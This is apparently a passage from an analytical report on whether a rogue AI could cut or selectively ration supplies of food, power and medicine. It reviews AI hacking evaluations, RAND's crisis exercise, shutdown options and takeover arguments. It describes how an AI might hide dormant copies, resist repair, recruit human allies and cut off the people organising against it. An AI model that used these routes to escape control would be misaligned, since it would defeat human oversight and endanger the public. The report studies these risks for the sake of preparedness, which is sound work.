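The security company Cato Networks also found more attempts to read data from industrial devices than to change their settings. Between September and November 2025, it counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from devices in 70 countries. All the attempts to change settings came from one machine.

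But sabotage could be rare for other reasons. Most of the attacks in Kaspersky's review were ordinary crime or spying, and a thief gains nothing by breaking a compressor. A state that could wreck a rival's power plant may hold back because it fears retaliation. The intruders at the wind and solar farms in Poland probably had enough access to interrupt generation but didn't, and nobody has established whether they lacked the skill or chose not to.

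Access has also been a bigger obstacle than the argument suggests, at least for AI. The early Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both stalled on Cooling Tower before reaching the industrial controls, and in Monterrey Claude could not get past the login. Recognising a gateway on a network is much easier than predicting what a valve will do to a compressor, so Help Net Security goes too far in taking the Monterrey case as a sign that models can now supply the missing knowledge.

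If models do come to supply the engineering knowledge, the effect will depend on how often attackers can get in. Suppose an attacker reaches a plant's controls one time in ten and, once there, knows what to do one time in ten. One attempt in 100 then succeeds. A model that always knows what to do would raise that to ten in 100, and if it also got in every time, every attempt would succeed. The Zero Energy results suggest that access is getting easier quickly, so more plants than before would be depending on attackers not knowing what to do once inside.

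Some of that knowledge is specific to one plant, such as which pump the engineers replaced last spring without updating the drawings. A model wouldn't learn this from general training, though it might find some of it in a company's maintenance records. Kaspersky's researchers think industrial firms are already asking public models for help with engineering problems, and they expect attackers to benefit eventually.

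Selectively restricting supplies takes less engineering knowledge than sabotaging equipment. The intruders in Ukraine in 2015 cut power by using the operators' own controls, and the criminals who stopped American pharmacy claims didn't need to know anything about medicine. To cut off supplies to a particular town, an AI would mainly need the customer records and the ordering system. A lack of engineering knowledge would therefore hinder an attack on compressors or turbines much more than an attempt to cut off customers.

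### The same models find weaknesses for defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the developers of Linux, which runs many servers and industrial devices, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month.

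In October, Anthropic (2026) began a programme that gives defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks access to its strongest models and on-site help from engineers. The programme's 11 partners include CrowdStrike and Hitachi. Anthropic admitted that its earlier work with partners had uncovered many weaknesses but had not yet reduced the risk enough. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

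An office can update its laptops overnight, but a plant may have to stop its machinery to install a security fix. If a plant does this only once a year, a newly found weakness stays open for six months on average, even if an AI model writes the fix in an hour. Companies that make industrial software may also lack money or access to the strongest models, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

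Defenders have about six months before similar abilities become widely available. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best downloadable models performed like private ones released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, downloadable models will match the May version of Mythos Preview by about the end of 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by about June 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether downloadable models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability. Once a model has been released for download, its makers can't withdraw it, and users can often remove its safeguards.

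Attackers are already using cheap models of this kind. On 24 November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the number of newly discovered weaknesses. Both reports may be right, because the AI-assisted attackers were using old weaknesses that their victims had never fixed. The agency expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

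### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and fixing a programming mistake wouldn't remove them.

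The companies told the US government about their findings and are keeping their methods secret. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

They did not name any algorithm, so we cannot yet tell whether any particular electricity meter, controller or payment system is affected. They also did not say whether the weaknesses would let someone read secret messages, forge signatures or do both. Forgery would matter more for supply, because British meters carry out signed commands.

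The announcement gives owners of long-lived equipment a reason to find out which cryptography they use and how they would replace it. Updating the equipment's software remotely would be much faster than visiting each site. But equipment usually accepts new software only with a valid signature, so owners would need to send the update while they could still trust the old signatures.

### From one break-in to months of control

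A test on a range ends when the model completes the last step. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and six months is about 280 times as long. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task that models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Its longest test task takes an expert 12 hours, while six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours. Going from 12 hours to 1,040 would take between six and seven doublings, or about two and a half years at that rate. AISI doesn't treat the trend as a forecast, and the models it tested in the spring were already ahead of the trend.

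Running a food or power system for months is also different work from breaking into one. An AI rationing groceries would have to keep supplying the shops that obeyed it, despite late lorries, wrong stock counts and broken freezers, while staff were trying to shut it out or had stopped coming to work.

None of these tests measures that ability. A test of it might give a model control of a simulated wholesaler that supplies 200 shops and ask it to keep ten of them short of stock for three months while delivering normally to the other 190. People playing the staff could telephone the shops, write paper orders and switch off the computers. The score would be the number of days the ten shops stayed short.

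## What crisis exercises and emergency plans found

If an AI took over the computers that run water and power, officials would have to decide what to switch off, probably before they knew what had happened. RAND, an American research organisation, studied that decision in a role-playing exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise over two months, starting in spring 2025.

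Each run lasted two hours. Between 11 and 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government.

The first turn opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, so their goals are unknown.

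### What the players chose

In every run, the players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and to cut critical infrastructure off from attack. They doubted that the government could do either. They had no list of the systems most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. They would have preferred to stop only the riskiest systems, but that required help from the companies that make and run them, some of which were foreign. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, in case infected software ignored an order to shut down. Players in two runs worried that putting switches in so many products could create security and civil rights problems.

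The players' biggest dilemma was how to respond to China. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to head off Chinese moves around Taiwan. But if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. Because these responses were incompatible, players badly wanted to know who the attacker was. In the meantime, they could agree on steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening defences around infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

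In the second turn, players in all four runs wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Two groups also discussed the public's role, without reaching agreement. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

Players in all four runs also said that the country would need backup systems for finance, food and health care, because the existing ones might be beyond recovery. They expected their own emergency measures to do serious economic and social harm but had no estimates of how much. As a rough estimate for food, a shop with five days' stock would be empty before the second turn began if a shutdown stopped all deliveries.

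Smith and colleagues list what players wished they had: faster analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, secure communications, backups for infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems. RAND may give players some of these in later runs to see how much they help. Smith and colleagues don't endorse a single course of action.

### What an exercise can show

RAND wrote the second turn in advance, so nothing the players ordered in the first could change it. A group that shut down half the country's control systems would not have had to deal with the resulting empty shops. The exercise is therefore poor evidence of whether officials' choices would work, though it is good evidence of what they would argue about and ask their staff to find out. It is not evidence that such an attack is likely, because the designers assumed one.

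Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing the aftermath of an AI disaster. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months, though OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, fairly criticized news media for treating such a scenario as evidence of the threat, partly because serious people are worried about it. Lawson also objected to the assumption that the public would panic, but panic buying did follow the Colonial Pipeline shutdown.

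Other recent exercises were also tabletop discussions, so nobody had to do physical work, such as loading a lorry, without a computer. In *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises on how governments and companies should share information about AI security incidents. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) report that two exercises run by their institute exposed a gap in people's understanding of what loss of control could lead to.

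### Three last resorts

Some Robot Insurgency players considered electromagnetic weapons. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines that option and two others that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and worldwide.

A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. At the strongest field Vermeer considers, 50,000 volts per metre, a wire 1 cm long picks up

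50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

which can destroy small components. Longer wires pick up more, and a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field tenfold. The pulse might therefore spare an AI's computers, which are mostly inside large buildings, and still wreck the power lines outside. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Other nuclear powers might mistake the first for an attack and retaliate.

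Vermeer expects massive damage to the power supply but doesn't examine food or medicine separately. Supplies of both would suffer badly, because refrigeration, water pumps and pharmacy computers would fail together over a huge area. Burnt-out equipment would need replacing before power could return, unlike Ukraine's breakers in 2015.

Shutting down the internet would disrupt industrial controls and finance, even though power stations and warehouses would be undamaged. Every supermarket and pharmacy would lose its electronic orders and approvals at once, so no unaffected competitor could take over. Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting the whole internet is impossible because networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points.

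Disabling the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, may be more practical, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. Local copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day. After that, the loss might hurt people more than the AI, because the AI could use the numerical addresses directly, while most shops and pharmacies could not.

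The third option is specialised AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. It could also slow down any warehouse or pharmacy system on the same machines. Vermeer considers an off switch for it desirable but optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. The other kind, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI and delete it. This would probably do the least harm to supplies if it worked. But to beat the rogue AI, it might need as much freedom, and people could then lose control of it too.

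Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan coordinated action before a crisis. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a single data centre, which would do far less harm to food and medicine supplies.

### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. The first kind needs a plan for containing the AI, removing it and recovering. A response plan is useless for the second kind, so people have to block the ways an AI could cause such an incident beforehand. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic permission, and power stations could have a physical off switch that software can't bypass. The robot scheme depends on cryptography, which can fail, as the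 weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show.

Gruetzemacher identifies five kinds of infrastructure that an AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. The order roughly reflects how much shutting each one down would harm people. The framework sorts containment measures into three classes. The last column of the table is an estimate based on past outages.

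| Class | What authorities shut down | Probable effect on supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Little, unless a big supplier's software runs there |
| 1 | Networks, groups of data centres or robots | Orders, card payments and pharmacy claims fail, but most machinery still works |
| 2 | Power and factories over a wide area | Refrigeration, water pumps and filling stations stop as well |

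Authorities would have to keep these measures in place until they had removed the AI, which might hide dormant copies of itself on home devices and restart them when restrictions eased. Gruetzemacher suggests restoring power but leaving networks off as one way to keep it contained. Warehouses would then have light and refrigeration but no electronic orders, so they would have to use standing orders and paper to keep people fed until the networks came back, possibly without telephones.

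Simple algebra shows why preparation would make leaders less hesitant to order a shutdown, as Gruetzemacher argues. Let p be the probability that the AI is as dangerous as it seems, L the number of people it would kill if nobody stopped it, q the chance that a shutdown would stop it, and H the number of people the shutdown itself would kill. A shutdown saves lives on average if

p × q × L > H.

Suppose L is 10 million, H is 1 million and the shutdown is certain to work. Leaders should act if they are more than 10% sure of the danger. If food stocks and manual fallback reduce H to 100,000, leaders need to be only 1% sure. But if the shutdown has a one-in-five chance of working, which may be optimistic given Vermeer's findings, the two thresholds rise to 50% and 5%.

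The argument is sound, but a government that ordered a shutdown whenever it was 1% sure would nearly always be wrong, and each mistake would kill 100,000 people. Preparation makes both justified and mistaken shutdowns easier to order. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

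Vermeer, Gruetzemacher and the RAND players all favour preparing in advance, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. Vermeer co-wrote the Robot Insurgency report, and Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper.

### What American grid operators practise

Electricity companies rehearse for disasters more than most suppliers do. NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, has run an exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011, and about 250 organisations took part in 2023. Participants respond to simulated attacks without cutting off any real customers.

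NERC also requires some practice. At least once every three years, operators must test each power station they rely on for a black start. Field staff who would do unusual switching work in a restart must get at least two hours' training every two years. Once a year, operators must show they can work for two continuous hours without their main control room, which is short compared with what the Ukrainian companies went through. The rules cover the high-voltage grid but not most local wires, although the 2015 attack in Ukraine was on local distribution companies.

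In November 2018, DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a more realistic drill on Plum Island, off Long Island, New York. Utility crews had to restart a small but real power grid while another team attacked it.

The national plan for a major cyberattack is much less practical. It dates from 2016, and CISA released a draft update in December 2024, according to Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. "Black" is the highest of six levels and means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives. The draft describes how agencies would coordinate, which would help, but a wholesaler would still need its own way to find and ship food.

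### Stocks in Finland and offline cards in Sweden

Finland relies heavily on stockpiles. Its government aims to hold at least six months' supply of grain, and the law requires drug companies and hospitals to keep between three and ten months' normal use of many essential medicines. In March 2020 the government released protective equipment from its emergency stocks for the pandemic, and although some of the masks were old, they still worked. This tested the stockpile in a real emergency, but it didn't test manual fallback, because the computers were working. In a cyberattack, staff would also need a paper record of where everything was and a mill with electricity to grind the grain.

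Sweden asks households to hold stocks too. In November 2024 its civil contingencies agency began sending every home a brochure that advises people to be able to manage for a week. If everyone did, seven days' food at home and five days' in the shops would last

12 / (1 − 0.4) = 20 days

with deliveries at 40% of normal, compared with about eight days for the shops' stock alone. Household stocks are also the hardest for an AI to ration, because no software has to approve opening a tin. But many families have no room or money for a week's extra food, and the advice is voluntary.

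In 2025 Sweden's central bank and the payments industry agreed to make offline card payments possible for essentials such as food, medicine and fuel by 1 July 2026. The system is meant to cover communication failures of up to seven days. It would also make selective throttling harder, because a terminal that can't contact the bank can't receive a new instruction to refuse a particular customer.

Offline card payments won't help if the tills fail. In July 2021 ransomware disabled the tills of the Swedish supermarket chain Coop, which had to close about 800 shops, many for days. Some might have stayed open for cash sales if they'd had printed price lists.

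## Could an AI keep supplies cut while people try to restore them?

In nearly all the outages so far, people restored supply without anyone fighting back. An AI that wanted to ration supplies for months would have to keep undoing their work, and five things would have to be true at once:

- The AI gets into enough of the systems that supply people.
- It stays in them while people try to remove it.
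- It can tell whom it is cutting off.
- It can restore supply to those who comply.
- People can't shut the AI itself down.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such an argument doesn't necessarily support the rest. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real chance could be higher, because an AI skilled enough to break in everywhere would probably also be good at hiding.

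### Getting in and staying in

Breaking into a single company looks feasible. GPT-6.2 Astra got through a well-secured simulated company network in every run, though nobody was defending it. The evidence on industrial controls is weaker. Mythos Preview completed an attack on a small simulated plant in three of ten attempts, and in Monterrey good passwords were enough to stop Claude. Rationing a country's bread would mean controlling dozens of companies' systems at once, and nobody has tested whether a model could do that. Rationing American prescriptions would take fewer break-ins, because in 2024 over 95% of pharmacy claims went through two switches, the networks that connect pharmacies to insurers.

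An AI might be able to keep supplies cut by using access it had been given, without having to break in. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence ministry that gives an AI access to its inventory, procurement, transport and budget systems. The AI starts rerouting supplies according to its own assessment of the threats. After six months the ministry can't easily override it without disrupting the ministry's own operations, and when a real shortage comes, front-line positions go without. A supermarket chain could become dependent on an AI in the same way, and its managers might resist attempts to remove the AI because most of its work would be useful.

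Whether an AI could stay in control is harder to judge, because almost no intruder has tried to. If defenders have the same chance h each day of finding a lasting repair, the AI's chance of still being in control after n days is (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Daily chance of a lasting repair (h) | Days until the AI has even odds of having lost control | Chance that it still has control after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
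| 5% | 14 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 69 | 16% |
| 0.4% | 173 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 84% |

Asahi took about two months to restore electronic ordering, apparently with nobody resisting the repair. To have even odds of lasting six months, an AI would have to make a similar recovery take about three times as long. That seems possible for an intruder that corrupts backups and returns after each repair. But the chance of recovery in any given month would rise over time, because defenders learn from failed repairs and can eventually stop relying on the software.

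### Repairs that shut the AI out

The simplest way to deal with an intruder that keeps coming back is to stop using the software. A crew can restore power by closing a breaker by hand, then disconnect the breaker's remote control so the AI can't use it to cut the power again. Two months after the 2015 attack, the Ukrainian companies were still working partly by hand.

Repairing the software leaves the AI a way back. If supply lasts U days between attacks and each repair takes R days, customers go without for this share of the time:

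R / (U + R)

Suppose each attack cuts supply for ten days, and the AI attacks again ten days after supply is restored. Customers then have no supply half the time. If crews can restore it by hand in one day, the share falls to 1/11, or 9%. If the crews also disconnect the remote controls, the AI can't repeat the attack, so customers lose only one day of supply.

Manual fallback works less well where people can't reach the goods, as in a dense storage grid, or where a meter accepts only signed commands. An AI that quietly altered stock records or old orders could also do damage for weeks before anyone switched to manual methods.

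### Seized goods, other suppliers and outside help

A government can also send soldiers to break into a warehouse and hand out the food, and an AI that has only software can't stop them. Seizure works best for goods already in storage, such as grain, tinned food and medicines, and it gives people time to restart production. Customers can also switch suppliers. RelayHealth took on much of Change Healthcare's traffic, and Kirin sold more beer while Asahi was taking orders by fax.

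These remedies depend on someone having spare goods, staff or capacity. An AI could make these spares scarce by acting in many places at once, much as attackers disrupted refrigeration at several competing French supermarket chains in one night. Suppose a country has ten equal regions with 100 repair crews each, and each region that hasn't been attacked can lend 20 crews. Each attacked region needs 1,000 crew-days of repairs.

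| Regions attacked | Crews available to each | Days to finish repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 + 9 × 20 = 280 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 100 + (5 × 20) / 5 = 120 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |

Attacking everywhere nearly triples the repair time, but repairs still finish after ten days unless the AI can undo them. People would also be certain to notice an attack on that scale.

### Choosing whom to cut off

An AI can reward obedience only if it knows who is obeying. Pharmacy claims identify patients and electricity meters identify households, but a supermarket's warehouse systems list only shops. The blockades of 2026 were poor at distinguishing one ship from another.

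Where the records exist, the AI would have plenty of capacity to read them. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run on the computers used to train it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years.

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year, or one for every 27 people. Karnofsky doesn't discuss supply, so using the copies to watch customers is an inference from his numbers.

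Supply is easy to restore when the AI has only withheld an approval. It can switch a meter back on within minutes, but it can't make spoiled meat edible again. To give people a reason to obey, it would also have to keep shops stocked in the places it favours, and nobody has tested whether a model could do that for months.

People who still have food can share it. If the AI cuts off a share t of all households and the others share equally with them, every household ends up with 1 − t of the normal amount. The others give up 0.1% of their food if one household in a thousand is cut off, and 10% if one in ten is. Neighbours can therefore easily feed a small group, and everybody would notice if the AI cut off a large one.

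A visible cut-off also gives people a shared reason to oppose the AI. A household without power has nothing to lose by demanding that the utility disconnect the AI, and its neighbours can see that they may be next. The utility has little reason to keep running software that cuts off its customers.

An AI could try to avoid this by hiding. Smith and colleagues found in RAND's exercise that officials needed to know who was attacking before they could choose a response. Victims who blame a software fault or a foreign state won't unite against an AI. But people can't obey a demand they have never heard, so an AI that stays completely hidden can hurt people but can't control them. To control them, it would need somebody else to make the demand, perhaps an official who announces that households must register to keep their electricity. Staff who believed the rule was lawful might enforce it without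 knowing where it came from.

### How much an AI needs people

If an AI cuts off food supplies, it may starve the people who keep it running. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too. People run the power stations, replace broken parts and make the chips, which last about five to seven years. Much of what chip engineers know is not written down.

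AI Impacts also considers how the AI might overcome its need for human engineers. It could learn these jobs itself, but it would have to practise to be sure of its skills, and people would notice an AI making chips much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could persuade or enslave the engineers, but it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who are spread around the world.

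AI Impacts makes its argument about extinction. It is weaker when applied to rationing because some shortages take years to hurt an AI. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, an AI that got no new chips would still have half of its computers after three years. Without electricity, it would stop as soon as its backup generators ran out of fuel. If an AI tried to ration food for six months, the operators of the power stations that supply its data centres would therefore have far more leverage over it than chip engineers, who would have little.

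An AI in that position would feed the operators first, but it would have to feed many other people too. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the research group METR, guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks an AI might still need tens of millions even if it made every decision and directed workers through earpieces. Machines might do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, for example, but somebody has to be there to do the rest.

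If the AI needs 30 million workers and each lives in a household of three, it would have to keep 90 million people supplied, plus the farmers and drivers who serve them. Any of those people could pass food to somebody the AI had cut off.

But an AI can need workers as a group without needing every one of them. If a power station has 60 operators and can run with 40, the AI can cut off supplies to 20 of them and still have electricity. The operators have power over it only if more than 20 stop work together, and an AI that reads their messages could cut off the organisers first. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that people who remain indispensable keep their bargaining power, but argues that mutual dependence between people and AI won't last if AI becomes far more capable.

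### Does it need robots?

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI that can't replace people remains vulnerable because it needs constant electricity and people don't. To replace them with ordinary robots, it would need its own chip factories and eventually an economy comparable in size to the world's. Other countries might notice this buildup and attack before it was finished.

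The post concludes that an AI would need robots to kill everyone and survive, but that it could rule without them "just by enslaving" people, perhaps through human leaders who hide its role. The post doesn't discuss supply chains, but rationing is one way to rule through people, so by the same reasoning an AI could ration supplies without robots, as long as enough people kept working.

Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety research, is more doubtful that an AI could rule without robots. It points out that the most dangerous physical actions currently need several people's cooperation, and that an AI that harms the people maintaining it undermines its own survival. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different people. Starving the staff of a power station it relies on would endanger the AI, but starving a distant town that does nothing for it might not.

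An AI's dependence on human workers can also shrink gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes machine-run industry in space that makes its own bulk materials but imports complex parts from Earth for a long time. On Earth, an AI might stop needing warehouse workers years before it could do without chip engineers. As robots took over more jobs, the AI would need to keep fewer people fed.

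### Shutting the AI down

Karnofsky thinks that people unplugging servers would make things harder for hostile AIs but wouldn't stop them, because the AIs could recruit human allies through threats, deception or genuine promises of better treatment. Those allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names. If a base set up this way gained enough weapons and supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

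Some conditions that could help an AI keep supplies cut already exist. Coefficient Giving notes that some people have come to believe that an AI system is sentient and have tried to carry out its wishes. Vox points out that models already run in several data centres at once, so switching off one building would not stop a model. Vermeer found no reliable way to stop a rogue AI worldwide.

But people can get their food back by disconnecting the AI from the warehouse or the grid, without destroying it. A copy that survives on a rented server abroad can't open a breaker that has no network connection. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a much better reason to think an AI could survive than to think it could keep control of supplies.

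Human allies could guard depots, drive lorries and stop repair crews for an AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which a minority of people, but more than a few percent, accept two AI systems as their government and help them win a global war. The AIs later build robots and no longer need the survivors. The story isn't evidence that people would side with an AI, but if enough did, they could surround a city and cut off its supplies. Working by hand would then not be enough to restore supply.

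### Would paying people work better?

Selective throttling would combine domination, which is illegitimate power over what people do, with incapacitation, which is the loss of people's ability to build a good life. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) treats these as separate harms. It mentions food and shelter only when defining incapacitation, so applying its argument to supply chains is an inference.

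Bales argues that an AI would have reason to dominate people only within a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A weaker AI couldn't dominate them, and a much stronger one would neither need their labour nor fear their resistance. He isn't sure that the zone exists. If it does, an AI would have reason to control people through rationing only within that zone, because a much stronger AI would gain nothing by rewarding obedience with food.

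Even within that zone, force might be a poor choice. People would retaliate, perhaps with help from AI systems they still controlled, so an AI might get the same labour more safely by paying for it. Karnofsky is less hopeful that other AIs would help people, because they might coordinate against people instead of keeping each other in check.

Bales's point about payment is convincing for most workers. An AI that pays a lorry driver doesn't have to watch for neighbours sharing food with the driver, or fight the crews trying to restore the driver's electricity. But money wouldn't win over people who were determined to switch the AI off. An AI might therefore pay most people and cut off only a few, which would attract little attention. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra finds it plausible that AIs could keep robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

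### A short shock, a long shortage and selective control

Arguments about AI and supplies often run together three outcomes that need very different things to be true.

| What has to be true | Short shock (days or weeks) | Long general shortage (months) | Long selective control (months or years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gets into enough systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It stays in them | No | Only if people could otherwise repair the damage quickly | Yes |
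| It can tell whom it is cutting off | No | No | Yes |
| It can restore supply | No | No | Yes |
| People can't shut it down | No | Only if it has to keep attacking | Yes |

Short supply disruptions have happened many times, and criminals caused several of them. An AI could very probably do the same. The Change Healthcare and Colonial Pipeline attacks are good evidence for this, but weak evidence that anyone could keep control of a supply system for a year.

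Whether a general shortage lasts long depends mostly on how much equipment people have to replace. An AI that ruined thousands of compressors or transformers could cause months of shortage even if engineers deleted it the next day. The Black Sea exporters recovered to about two-fifths of normal in four months, which gives some idea of how slowly people replace a large physical loss. People could also cause such a shortage by shutting down networks and power to contain an AI, as Gruetzemacher's framework allows.

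Keeping selective control for a long time requires all five conditions, and no known case has come close through software alone. Governments have managed something similar through permits and certificates, but they had officials and police to enforce them. Without such allies, an AI could probably do no more than quietly refuse supplies to a small number of people, for example through pharmacy claims or electricity meters.

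Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish between a disaster from which people can recover and a permanent loss of their influence over the future. A shortage that kills many people could still be recoverable. Selective control might kill far fewer but be worse in this respect if it stopped people from ever organising to end it.

### What happens as fewer people can do the work by hand

Manual work protects people better against a selective cut than against a general one. Suppose people can deliver a share m of normal supply by hand and send it wherever they like. If the AI cuts off a share t of the population and serves everyone else normally, manual deliveries can replace everything it withholds as long as

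m ≥ t.

If m is 0.4, a general cut-off leaves everyone on 40% of normal supply, but a selective cut leaves people short only if the AI targets more than 40% of the population. If m falls to 0.05, targeting just over one person in 20 is enough. The rule assumes that people notice who is going without and have goods that the AI doesn't control.

Companies have weak reasons to keep m high. Suppose manual fallback costs a firm 1% of its profits every year, and would save it 30% of a year's profits in an outage that comes once in 50 years. The saving averages 0.6% a year, so the firm does better by dropping the fallback. Its customers would lose much more in the outage, but the firm doesn't bear those losses.

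*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a similar problem over generations. People who stay independent of AI have slightly fewer children in normal times, but only they have children when AI systems fail. The penalty that people can impose on disobedient AIs is proportional to the share of people who are independent. Obedient AIs outgrow the others only if that share is greater than

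c / π_max,

where c is the cost of obedience to an AI and π_max is the penalty that a fully independent population could impose. If obedience costs an AI 10% of its growth and the maximum penalty is 40%, more than a quarter of people have to stay independent. The paper finds that independence can survive and still be too low for control. Real companies change their methods much faster than people evolve, so a country could lose its manual skills within one working generation.

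Manual fallback may also deter an attack. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI considering a takeover would be less certain of success against a society that could withstand emergency shutdowns. This would deter only an AI that cared about its chances of success, and only if the fallback worked well enough to lower them.

Rationing might be most useful to an AI after people have lost their manual skills but before robots have replaced their labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human workers before fully autonomous robot factories replace them. Cotra describes a more extreme world, in which people would be worse than useless at any physical task and every country would rely on an automated military. AIs could then take over easily, and would not need to ration food to get people to work.

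Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI could sustain itself without people within 10 years, while Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. Lee also expects an AI could run a society through workers with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything people do, but he doesn't think the workers would put up with it.
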